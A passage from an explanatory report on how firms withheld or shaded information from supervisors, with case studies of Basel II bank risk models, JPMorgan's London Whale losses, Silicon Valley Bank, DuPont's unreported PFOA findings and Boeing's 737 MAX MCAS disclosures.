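- **Lack of skill.** A weak bank might both lose capital and make poor estimates, but its errors should then go in both directions.
- **Optimism.** Some banks may be more relaxed about risk, and therefore hold less capital and give lower estimates. But the link also appeared within individual banks over time, which a permanent difference in attitude cannot explain.
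- **Choosiness.** A bank may join only the loans that it considers unusually safe. The link remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for how many of the available loans each bank joined. It was even stronger among lead banks in newly made loans, which have less freedom to pick and choose.

The link was also stronger for large loans, where a low risk estimate saves more capital, and for private companies, which outsiders know less about. Estimates from banks with little capital explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks left out relevant information.

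These comparisons show that banks disagreed in a predictable direction, but not which banks were right, because Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with actual defaults. On average, only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, so the median was a rough benchmark. Some banks were also still preparing to use their models, and the estimates from those models did not yet determine the banks' capital.

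Behn and colleagues were able to make the comparison with defaults using loans of at least €1.5 million from the German central bank's register. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach after Basel II took effect in 2007. These were the largest banks and made about half of the loans.

The banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, usually over about five years. They estimated the probability of default whether or not a loan had moved, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for loans that had. The same company could therefore borrow from one bank whose estimate counted towards capital requirements and another whose estimate didn't. The estimates that counted were 22 to 29% lower for the same company in the same year. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by roughly 12.5 to 17.5%.

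The lower estimates also fell short of actual default rates. By a rough calculation, using the actual rates would have raised the banks' required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. In a 2016 version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall in the estimates at between 0.5 and 1 percentage point.

The same banks' estimates were biased downward only for loans where the estimates affected capital. This gap persisted through both a downturn and a recovery, so a recession, which can make honest forecasts too low, does not easily explain it. Neither does the order in which banks moved their portfolios, because they had to start with models that performed well and had plenty of data, and those estimates should have been more accurate. The bias was also larger where banks had more to gain from it, and where the rules let them estimate more of the inputs themselves.

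Interest rates give the best indication of what the banks knew. Behn and colleagues found that banks charged higher rates on the loans whose risk they underreported, which suggests that someone at the bank had recognised the risk. However, the researchers could infer rates for only a small part of the sample, using repayment schedules and company accounts. The staff who set a loan's interest rate may also be different from those who build the capital model.

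When an existing lending relationship moved to the new approach, the estimated probability of default did not change significantly, which counts against the idea that bankers simply rewrote their figures. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues think banks used the discretion the rules gave them to reduce their capital requirements, and they do not allege fraud.

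Banks can understate their risk without anyone deciding to deceive a supervisor. If managers question every model that gives a high risk figure and accept every model that gives a low one, the bank will end up with a biased set of models even if its analysts are honest. The statistical studies are good evidence that capital incentives affected what banks reported, but they do not show what individual bankers knew or intended.

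### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The traders worked in London for the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. Others in the market called one of them the London Whale because his positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal emails, recorded phone calls and supervisory records, and published its findings in 2013 as *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

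The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. In January 2012, the office's value-at-risk exceeded its internal limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days in a row. At the end of the month, the office adopted a new model that cut its reported value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach even though the traders had not reduced their positions, and they went on to add more.

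The bank later found serious errors in how its staff had implemented the model. They had to copy data by hand between spreadsheets, and according to the bank's investigation, one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look less volatile. In May the bank went back to the old model and revised the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

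The new model may have begun as an honest improvement. The office had started work on it in 2011, some staff thought the old model overstated risk, and the bank's reviewers approved the change. The spreadsheet error looks like an accident. But the office was over its limit and under orders to reduce its risk-weighted assets, so it had good reason to welcome a lower figure, and it would probably have checked more carefully if the new model had doubled its value-at-risk.

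The bank's dealings with its supervisor are harder to excuse. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large US banks, relied on the bank's regular reports to follow the portfolio. The subcommittee found that the bank omitted portfolio-specific figures from these reports and did not tell the OCC how fast the portfolio was growing. Some of the investment office's monthly reports stopped arriving. When OCC staff asked about the trades in April, after press coverage, the bank replied with general assurances and aggregate data that did little to explain the positions.

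In a separate dispute, the bank had stopped sending the OCC daily profit-and-loss reports from its investment bank. The subcommittee reported that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, considered them too much information to provide. The reports would not have revealed the London trades, which were made in a different part of the bank, but the dispute shows how much the OCC depended on the bank's cooperation.

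Some of the conduct went beyond selective disclosure, because the losses the traders recorded would themselves have misled a supervisor. The traders had stopped valuing their positions near the midpoint of market prices and switched to more favourable ones. By 16 March they had recorded losses of $161 million for the year. Midpoint prices would have put the losses at $593 million.

The subcommittee also blamed the OCC, whose staff had not noticed that the monthly reports were missing, had not investigated repeated breaches of risk limits, and had not questioned a model change that halved the reported risk. The staff could have seen the missing reports and the sudden fall in value-at-risk without access to the traders' files. In 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to US and British authorities.

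### Silicon Valley Bank

Better reporting would have done less to prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Its public accounts showed that, by the end of 2022, its unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, almost as large as its shareholders' equity. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

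Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of how the Fed had supervised the bank, published in April 2023. He found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and that they did too little about the problems they did identify. In late 2021 they issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back. They noted weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were still preparing to downgrade its rating for this risk when the bank failed.

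The bank had also made its risk look smaller. In April 2022, when its internal model showed that it was over its limit for interest-rate risk, it changed the assumption about how long depositors would leave their money. The reported risk fell, although the bank held the same bonds and owed the same deposits. Barr's review called the change poorly supported. The change resembles JPMorgan's change of model ten years earlier, but this bank's supervisors already had enough information to act without an accurate figure.

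Barr attributed part of the delay to lighter rules for banks of this size and to a policy shift under his predecessor that made supervisors reluctant to escalate without more evidence. This explanation deserves some caution because he was reviewing his own institution and decisions made before his appointment. The delay itself is better established. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, separately concluded that supervisors had identified problems at the bank but had been slow to escalate them. In August 2022, Federal Reserve staff began drafting a formal agreement that would have required the bank to fix its weaknesses, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later. At that point the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks.

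## DuPont and the unreported findings on PFOA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lacked important facts about PFOA, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had most of the facts they needed and were slow to use them. PFOA, or perfluorooctanoic acid, is a synthetic chemical that DuPont began using in 1951 to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. DuPont measured PFOA in its workers' blood and in its neighbours' tap water. The law required the company to report evidence of a substantial risk but let it judge first what qualified. EPA received some of the most important results nearly 20 years after DuPont obtained them, from a lawyer who was suing the company.

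### A duty to report bad news

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 requires anyone who manufactures, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They don't have to report information they know EPA already has. EPA's original guidance gave them 15 working days to report.

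The evidence does not have to be conclusive. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that a company should weigh the seriousness of an effect against its likelihood, and that the likelihood of exposure matters less when the effect is more serious. For cancer and birth defects, a finding in animals can be enough by itself. A company should report such a finding even if the compound is still in development and the company knows of nobody who has been exposed to it. It should not consider the chemical's economic benefits.

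The company judges first whether a finding meets this standard, as AI developers do for incidents under California's SB 53. EPA can disagree and seek a penalty, but only if it learns of the finding. By 1991 its enforcement cases had shown that some companies were weighing a worrying result against everything else they knew about a chemical, deciding that the result did not matter, and not reporting it. EPA considered this a misreading of the law, because assessing the overall risk was EPA's job and required the raw findings. A company toxicologist could easily make this mistake in good faith, since toxicologists normally weigh all the evidence.

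Section 8(e) does not require companies to run tests, so a company can avoid reporting risks by not investigating them. DuPont, however, had its own toxicology laboratory and did investigate.

### What DuPont found

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) is a peer-reviewed study of what the makers of PFOA and related chemicals knew, based on 39 internal industry documents from 1961 to 2006. It reports that DuPont's chief of toxicology found in 1961 that Teflon dispersing agents enlarged the livers of rats at low doses. By 1970 the company's laboratory had found C8, the industry's name for PFOA, to be "highly toxic when inhaled". A 1979 report described two dogs that died two days after a single dose. The first two findings predate the Toxic Substances Control Act, so DuPont did not violate section 8(e) by keeping them to itself at the time.

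In 1978 a company doctor, Y. L. Power, wrote that he was disturbed to find borderline raised liver readings in 60% of 31 exposed employees, although he thought the readings were not clinically significant and the group was too small for statistics. Raised liver enzymes were also nearly four times as common among employees who worked near Teflon as in a comparison group. DuPont had two laboratories repeat the tests. The results followed the same trend, but the laboratories used different normal ranges, and DuPont adopted the more permissive one. It then reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a work-related health problem. Laboratories can have good reasons for using different ranges, but section 8(e) set a much lower standard for reporting than conclusive evidence.

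In 1980, the medical director of 3M, which made PFOA and supplied it to DuPont, published the finding that PFOA-like chemicals built up in the blood of 3M's own workers. DuPont's findings in 1981 went further. In April of that year, DuPont began identifying female employees for blood tests, according to a July 2003 letter in the archive ToxicDocs. The letter also quotes answers stating that about 60 women were in areas of possible exposure and that at least two of them were pregnant. EPA later listed exhibits for its case against DuPont, including a proposal dated 13 April 1981 to study pregnancy outcomes at the plant and a memo dated 14 May on blood analysis.

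Gaber and colleagues describe a record of eight pregnancies. Two of the babies had eye defects, and a third child had PFOA in its umbilical cord blood. Eight pregnancies are far too few to show what caused the defects, though 3M had recently seen eye changes in the fetuses of exposed rats. The cord blood showed that PFOA could pass from a woman to her fetus. EPA based its case on this transfer, for which it previously had only animal data.

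In 1981 DuPont moved female employees out of areas of the plant where they might be exposed to C8 and told them to consult a doctor before becoming pregnant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger*. That April it told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at DuPont and that it would investigate further. The transfers suggest that somebody at DuPont took the findings seriously, just as the German banks' interest rates suggested there were risks missing from their models. The transfers do not prove that managers thought the danger was substantial, since a careful company might take such a step on weak evidence, but section 8(e) also applies to evidence well short of proof.

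The company also tested drinking water in nearby homes and businesses. Its own guideline for PFOA in the community's water was 1 part per billion. According to a 2005 EPA memorandum explaining the agency's settlement with DuPont, the company understood in 1987 that water in some homes exceeded this guideline, and confirmed it in 1988 and 1991.

| Finding | When DuPont had it | When EPA learned of it | Who told EPA |
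|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA passes from a pregnant worker to her fetus | 1981 | 6 March 2001 | Opposing lawyer |
| Tap water in homes exceeds DuPont's guideline | 1987, confirmed in 1988 and 1991 | 6 March 2001 | Opposing lawyer |
| Three studies of rats that inhaled related chemicals | July and August 1997 | December 2004 or January 2005 | DuPont |
| Raised PFOA in the blood of 12 local residents | Late July or early August 2004 | September 2004 | Opposing lawyer |
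| Raised PFOA in the blood of 10 other residents | Samples from 2002; EPA alleged a delay of under three months | 20 December 2004 | DuPont |

According to Gaber and colleagues, by 1991 regulators had received reports of PFOA in the local aquifer and were regulating the plant's discharges. DuPont concluded that year that it did not need to notify EPA because, on the information it had, there was no health hazard. By EPA's account, the information regulators lacked was how much PFOA was in household tap water.

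### How the documents came out

On 5 May 1997, EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, as the plant's hazardous-waste permit allowed it to do. The agency wanted to judge whether a safety level that DuPont was proposing for PFOA was appropriate. DuPont replied a month later with some toxicological data but left out the 1981 pregnancy blood results. If EPA's account is right, this is a clear case of selective disclosure, because DuPont gave an incomplete answer to a direct question and the answer made the chemical look safer.

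The results came out through a lawsuit. Robert Bilott, a lawyer in Ohio, represented the Tennant family, who were suing DuPont over PFOA-laced sludge on their land. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. DuPont had to hand over internal papers, and Bilott sent copies to EPA on 6 March 2001. (EPA's memorandum says that he got them in a class action. Gaber and colleagues trace them to the Tennant case, which fits the dates better, because they place the residents' class action later.)

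Unlike the agency, Bilott had a client whose land was contaminated, so he knew where to look, and a court to enforce his requests. Neither advantage depended on DuPont's view of what counted as a substantial risk. But people usually can't sue until somebody suspects harm, and many such cases end in settlements that keep the documents private.

EPA then took more than three years to act on the reporting failures. In April 2003 the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, asked the agency to investigate after searching the section 8(e) files for DuPont's reports on PFOA and finding no record of the 1981 blood study. EPA was already reviewing the chemical's risks and published a preliminary assessment that year, but it did not file its complaint until 8 July 2004. DuPont's silence cannot explain this delay, because it began after EPA had the documents.

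### The complaint and the settlement

EPA's first complaint alleged that DuPont had failed to report the transfer of PFOA to the fetus, had failed to report the contamination of drinking water, and had violated its waste permit with its incomplete answer in 1997. In December 2004 the agency added a fourth count, over blood tests that Bilott had sent it in September. The 12 residents had between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion of PFOA in their blood, roughly 3 to 26 times EPA's estimated average for the US population.

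During the settlement talks, DuPont sent EPA 41 boxes of documents on PFOA. Most of the material had already reached the agency. EPA identified only three studies in the boxes that DuPont should have reported but had not, all on rats that had inhaled related chemicals. This suggests that DuPont did not hide everything it learned. The rat studies and the blood tests of the 10 other residents brought the total to eight counts.

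DuPont denied breaking the law. The Los Angeles Times quoted DuPont's general counsel, Stacey Mobley, as saying that the complaint was about "administrative reporting", not the safety of its products. On the pregnancy results, the company argued that it had already given EPA similar data from animals, and that the human data only confirmed them and did not show a substantial risk. This argument has some force, since EPA did have evidence of transfer in animals. But confirmation in humans is important because a chemical can behave differently in people and rats.

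EPA calculated that the maximum penalty for the pregnancy results alone was $183.8 million, based on 7,204 days of not reporting them at $25,000 a day, rising to $27,500 a day from early 1997. It doubted it could get close to that amount. No judge had ever imposed the daily maximum for a section 8(e) violation. If the judge decided that the missing data had not directly disrupted EPA's work, the figure would be divided by 30 under the agency's own policy, leaving $6.1 million. DuPont could also invoke the five-year time limit on civil penalties. If that limited the penalty to days within the five years before the complaint, the maximum would be $16.6 million. The penalty would fall to about $550,000 if the judge accepted both arguments, or to zero if the judge ruled that the whole claim was too old.

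EPA argued that each day of silence was a new violation, and some precedents supported it. If DuPont's view of the time limit had prevailed, a company that hid a result for 20 years could have paid a smaller penalty than one that hid it for five, which would have given companies a reason to stay silent longer.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Of the project money, $5 million was for research into whether some of its products break down into PFOA and $1.25 million was for safer chemistry teaching in local schools. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. According to the engineering magazine ENR, DuPont said the settlement closed the matter "without any admission of liability". An administrative judge had earlier declined to rule for either side on the water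 and permit counts without a hearing, so no tribunal decided whether DuPont had broken the law.

### Six days of revenue

Gaber and colleagues put DuPont's revenue from PFOA at $1 billion a year, a figure they take from EWG's account of a company filing. The full $16.5 million settlement for DuPont's failure to report findings for nearly two decades would equal about six days of that revenue. Revenue overstates what was at stake, because most of it covers costs. If the profit margin had been 10%, the settlement would have equaled about two months of profit.

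EPA considered increasing the penalty to cancel out what DuPont had gained by not reporting, but decided against it because the gain, as calculated by its existing methods, was much smaller than the penalty. Those methods probably counted the cost of preparing and sending a report, which is trivial. The larger possible gain was the chance to keep using PFOA for years without the restrictions that a report might have brought, and nobody knows how much that was worth. Even if EPA had received the pregnancy data in 1981, it might have done little with them.

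DuPont paid far more to its neighbours than to the agency. It agreed in 2004 to pay at least $108 million to settle the residents' class action, according to ENN's *DuPont Rebuts Charges it Failed to Notify Regulators about Chemical Spills*. That settlement also funded a panel of scientists, who from 2011 reported links between PFOA and illnesses including kidney and testicular cancer. A $670.7 million settlement in 2017 resolved the claims of more than 3,500 people. These settlements were for harm, not for failing to report, but a company deciding whether to disclose a finding would have to consider both kinds of liability.

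EPA's memorandum says that companies sent it significantly more section 8(e) reports and other useful information after the complaint. This is plausible, but the agency gives no figures and was defending its own settlement. EPA later used information from the case for orders about drinking water near the plant.

### Old studies at a discount

Other companies also had unreported studies. In February 1991 EPA invited companies to search their files and hand in anything they should have reported under section 8(e). Some had told the agency they were afraid to look, because finding an old study would expose them to large fines accumulated over years. The Compliance Audit Program offered them fixed penalties, an early example of the discounts for self-reporting that economists have since analysed.

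A company that joined paid $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In return, EPA gave up all other civil penalties for reporting those studies late. The company had to accept that each study it submitted counted as a violation, and it waived its right to a hearing. If it left out a study that EPA later judged reportable, the ordinary penalties still applied. Companies originally had until October 1991 to finish, but EPA allowed extensions for companies with many records.

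More than a hundred companies took part and submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. At face value, this means American chemical companies had withheld thousands of warnings in the law's first 14 years. The reporting system had missed a great deal unless nearly all of the submissions were unnecessary.

But the terms also encouraged companies to submit studies that the law did not require. Suppose a company was unsure whether it had been required to report an animal study that, if so, was one year overdue. EPA later penalized less serious violations at one-thirtieth of $25,000 per day, and at that rate leaving the study out could cost about $304,000. Paying $6,000 to submit it was the cheaper choice if the company thought there was at least a 2% chance that EPA would find the study and judge it reportable. For older studies, an even smaller chance was enough. The $1 million cap strengthened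 the incentive, because a company that submitted 167 animal studies could add more for free. Several companies paid the full $1 million.

The total is therefore a poor measure of how often companies broke the law. The agreement treated every submission as a violation, so the settlements do not separate serious warnings from precautionary ones. The total could also be too low, since companies that did not join the programme submitted nothing under it, and those that joined could still overlook or withhold a study. Over-reporting took up EPA staff time, which the agency reduced by requiring a cover letter with each study that named the chemical and summarised the harmful effects.

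The programme later weakened EPA's case over the drinking water in West Virginia. Between 1991 and 1996 the agency issued notices, amendments and waivers that left it unclear when companies had to report environmental contamination. DuPont argued that EPA had waived its right to enforce the rule, and the judge said she had "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. EPA limited its claim on this count to the years from 1992 to 1996, which reduced the potential penalty to about $1 million, and recognised that it might recover nothing.

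DuPont had joined the programme and settled its violations through it in October 1996. EPA did not learn of the 1981 pregnancy results until more than four years later, when Bilott sent them to the agency.

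## Boeing and the description of the 737 MAX flight control software

Boeing gave software on its 737 MAX airliner, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), much more power to push the aircraft's nose down. It told some officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the change, but not the officials who decided how much training pilots would need. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS reacted to false sensor readings on two nearly new aircraft, one flown by Lion Air and the other by Ethiopian Airlines. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

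### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Before a US airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to approve it. This requires checking the design and test results against federal standards, and the FAA leaves much of this work to the manufacturer's own employees. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer runs a unit of staff who can approve designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members at the time of the crashes, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

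The FAA has delegated work in this way for decades, mainly because manufacturers have more engineers than it does and know their own aircraft better. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself. Flying also became much safer during those decades. But until 2009, FAA engineers supervised the individual Boeing employees who acted for them, whereas under the present programme those employees answer to Boeing managers.

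Delegation can narrow the supervisory information gap only if the person acting for the supervisor, who sees the firm's data every day, passes on what matters. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, gives several examples of the FAA's representatives at Boeing failing to do so. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA. An internal email from 2013 shows a representative agreeing to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, speed trim, to avoid stricter certification requirements and effects on pilot training.

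### How the software gained power

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines and their position under the wings made the nose pitch up in a sharp turn at high speed. Airline pilots would not normally fly this manoeuvre, but the aircraft had to handle it acceptably to meet federal standards. MCAS brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

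Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to deal with that. The table gives speeds as fractions of the speed of sound. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air.

| | Original design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which MCAS could act | Mach 0.6 to 0.8 | Mach 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Furthest it could move the stabiliser in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
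| What triggered it | A high angle of attack together with strong g-forces | A high angle of attack alone |

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The original design also required high g-forces, so a broken sensor alone could not trigger MCAS in ordinary flight. In the final design, a broken sensor alone could trigger it, even just after take-off, when pilots have little height in which to recover. If they used their electric controls to bring the nose back up, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

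On 28 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit realised that the crew should cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

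### Two offices with different information

Two separately managed groups at the FAA evaluate a new airliner. One decides whether the aircraft meets airworthiness standards. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots of the previous version need. At Boeing, technical pilots dealt with the Aircraft Evaluation Group, and a separate team dealt with the airworthiness staff.

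Boeing wanted the evaluation group to require no more than Level B training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. Level D training generally required time in a full-flight simulator. Boeing estimated that simulator training would cost $243.6 million, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In 2014 one technical pilot wrote to another that nothing could be allowed to jeopardise Level B.

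Boeing accepted as true the statement of facts in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the U.S. Department of Justice. According to this statement, Boeing told the evaluation group in June 2015 that MCAS could act only in the high-speed turn. Boeing later widened MCAS's speed range but told only the airworthiness staff. In August 2016 the evaluation group provisionally chose Level B, partly based on the old description.

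In a June 2020 review of the timeline, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to the flight control software but that key certification engineers said they did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change.

On 15 November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, was flying a simulator when MCAS came on at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that this meant he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. Two days later the evaluation group sent Boeing a draft of its training report. Boeing returned it with Forkner's proposal to delete a reference to MCAS, on the grounds that the system operated outside the normal range of flight. He repeated the request in January 2017.

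That reason was correct in 2015, but the redesign made it false. If Forkner understood this when he gave that reason, he went beyond selective disclosure. The group removed MCAS from its report and confirmed Level B in July 2017. Airlines based their manuals and training on that report.

### What Boeing withheld, what the FAA never pieced together and what nobody tested

Boeing withheld other information besides the wider speed range. The House committee found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, and that Boeing kept delivering them after learning this and did not tell the FAA. Boeing had also recorded that one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.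 The committee called Boeing's failure to disclose the result inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to report it. Unlike Volkswagen, which used software to rig emissions tests, Boeing had not rigged the simulator test.

The FAA already had some of the important facts, so demanding more data would not have solved every problem. Its flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked at low speed, and its evaluation group knew that pilots would receive no training on it, but nobody put the two facts together. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Presenting MCAS as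 part of speed trim, and not classifying it as critical to safety, probably made it easier to overlook.

Boeing's most dangerous assumption was that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it quickly. It had run simulator tests in which MCAS moved the stabiliser unexpectedly, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that these tests had not reproduced the sensor failure itself. A failed sensor also sets off other alarms, so the crew has to find the cause of the dive while dealing with several warnings. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* notes that the NTSB later made recommendations about such assumptions and about crews facing multiple alerts.

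Boeing's ignorance is hard to excuse, because a few more simulator sessions would have cost little compared with developing an airliner. That ignorance was not necessarily strategic. The engineers may have trusted an assumption that the industry had used for years, although the 10-second result should have made them doubt it.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew much more. It ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the malfunction, and in December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March 2019. By then the FAA, like Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, had enough information to act.

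### Three accounts of who was responsible

The U.S. Department of Justice blamed the two technical pilots. It said that they discovered the wider speed range in November 2016, understood that it mattered to the evaluation group, and concealed it to protect Level B. The department decided that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. It took into account that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the change.

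Boeing accepted these facts in 2021. Elsewhere it had defended its wider conduct, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification complied with the rules. Both positions can be true, because a company can follow the certification process while two employees mislead one office. This account also suited Boeing because it did not implicate senior managers.

Forkner rejected it. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021, and he went on trial in Texas the following March on four counts of wire fraud. The judge had already dismissed two other counts, of fraud involving aircraft parts, ruling that software was not a "part". Forkner's lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had never properly told him about the redesign, that his message was about a malfunctioning simulator, and that the company and the government were making him a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him after less than two hours.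 Prosecutors never charged his colleague.

The acquittal means the jury was not convinced beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner had committed fraud. Boeing's admission does not prove that he had, because he was not a party to the agreement and Boeing had strong reasons to sign it. The statement of facts does contain evidence against him, including that a senior engineer confirmed to him at about that time that MCAS could act outside the high-speed turn.

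Neither version explains the months before November 2016. By the prosecutors' own account, the people responsible for informing the evaluation group did not know about the redesign when the group provisionally chose Level B. Boeing's engineers knew, but the company had no reliable way to inform the employees who spoke to this part of the FAA. Any deception by the pilots would have come later and prolonged the effects of this internal gap.

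The House committee put more of the blame on Boeing's management, which it accused of cutting costs and protecting the schedule, and on the FAA, which it said had grown too close to the company. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that the committee's Republicans called these findings partisan. The criticism of the FAA has some independent support from the inspector general's conclusions and from a draft survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, in which 43% of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much certification work to industry.

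### The criminal case against Boeing

The 2021 agreement let Boeing avoid prosecution for conspiracy to defraud the United States if it met certain conditions for three years. Boeing had to pay $2.51 billion, made up of a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The fine was the lowest that the sentencing guidelines suggested, and it equalled what Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. If a fine only takes back the gain, a firm can profit from misleading a regulator without risking a loss. The crashes and the 20-month grounding cost Boeing far more, but it would have avoided those costs if the aircraft had not crashed, even if it had withheld the same information from the FAA.

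Two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department offered a deal that required neither a guilty plea nor a conviction.

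Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms of the deal: another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families, and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing at trial. O'Connor thought the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because, he said, he had no authority to refuse.

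Some families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. At a hearing on the appeal, Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families had supported the deal (WTOP News, 2026, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*). The court rejected the appeal on 31 March 2026. The families' lawyer objected that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now considered it too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*). In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), and no jury has ever considered the charge against Boeing itself.

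In 2022, when O'Connor had to decide whether the passengers counted as crime victims, he concluded that accurate information would have led to training that would have prevented both crashes. This is plausible, since the third pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight saved the aircraft with a simple remedy, but it is still a judgement about what the FAA, two foreign airlines and their crews would have done.

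### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or operate critical controls without a command from the pilots. MCAS fits this description. Manufacturers must also report changes that would materially alter what they have submitted, and the FAA must make sure the flight manuals describe these systems. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

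This duty leaves less to the firm's judgement than DuPont's duty to report substantial risks did. An aircraft maker mainly has to decide whether a system acts without the pilots, which is usually easier for the firm to judge and for the FAA to check than whether a risk is substantial. The rule is less useful against untested assumptions, because a manufacturer can report only the failure modes it has identified.

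Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit individually and assign its own staff to advise the unit's members. The Act forbids managers to interfere with the members' work. The FAA also cannot delegate certain decisions about critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. For each new airliner type, the agency must assemble a team of specialists from different disciplines. Such a team might have helped the FAA combine what its two offices knew about MCAS.

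Early reviews were critical. The inspector general's February 2021 report made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quoted the report's conclusion that "much work remains". The report appeared only two months after the Act passed, so it is better evidence of the problems Congress was trying to solve than of the Act's results.

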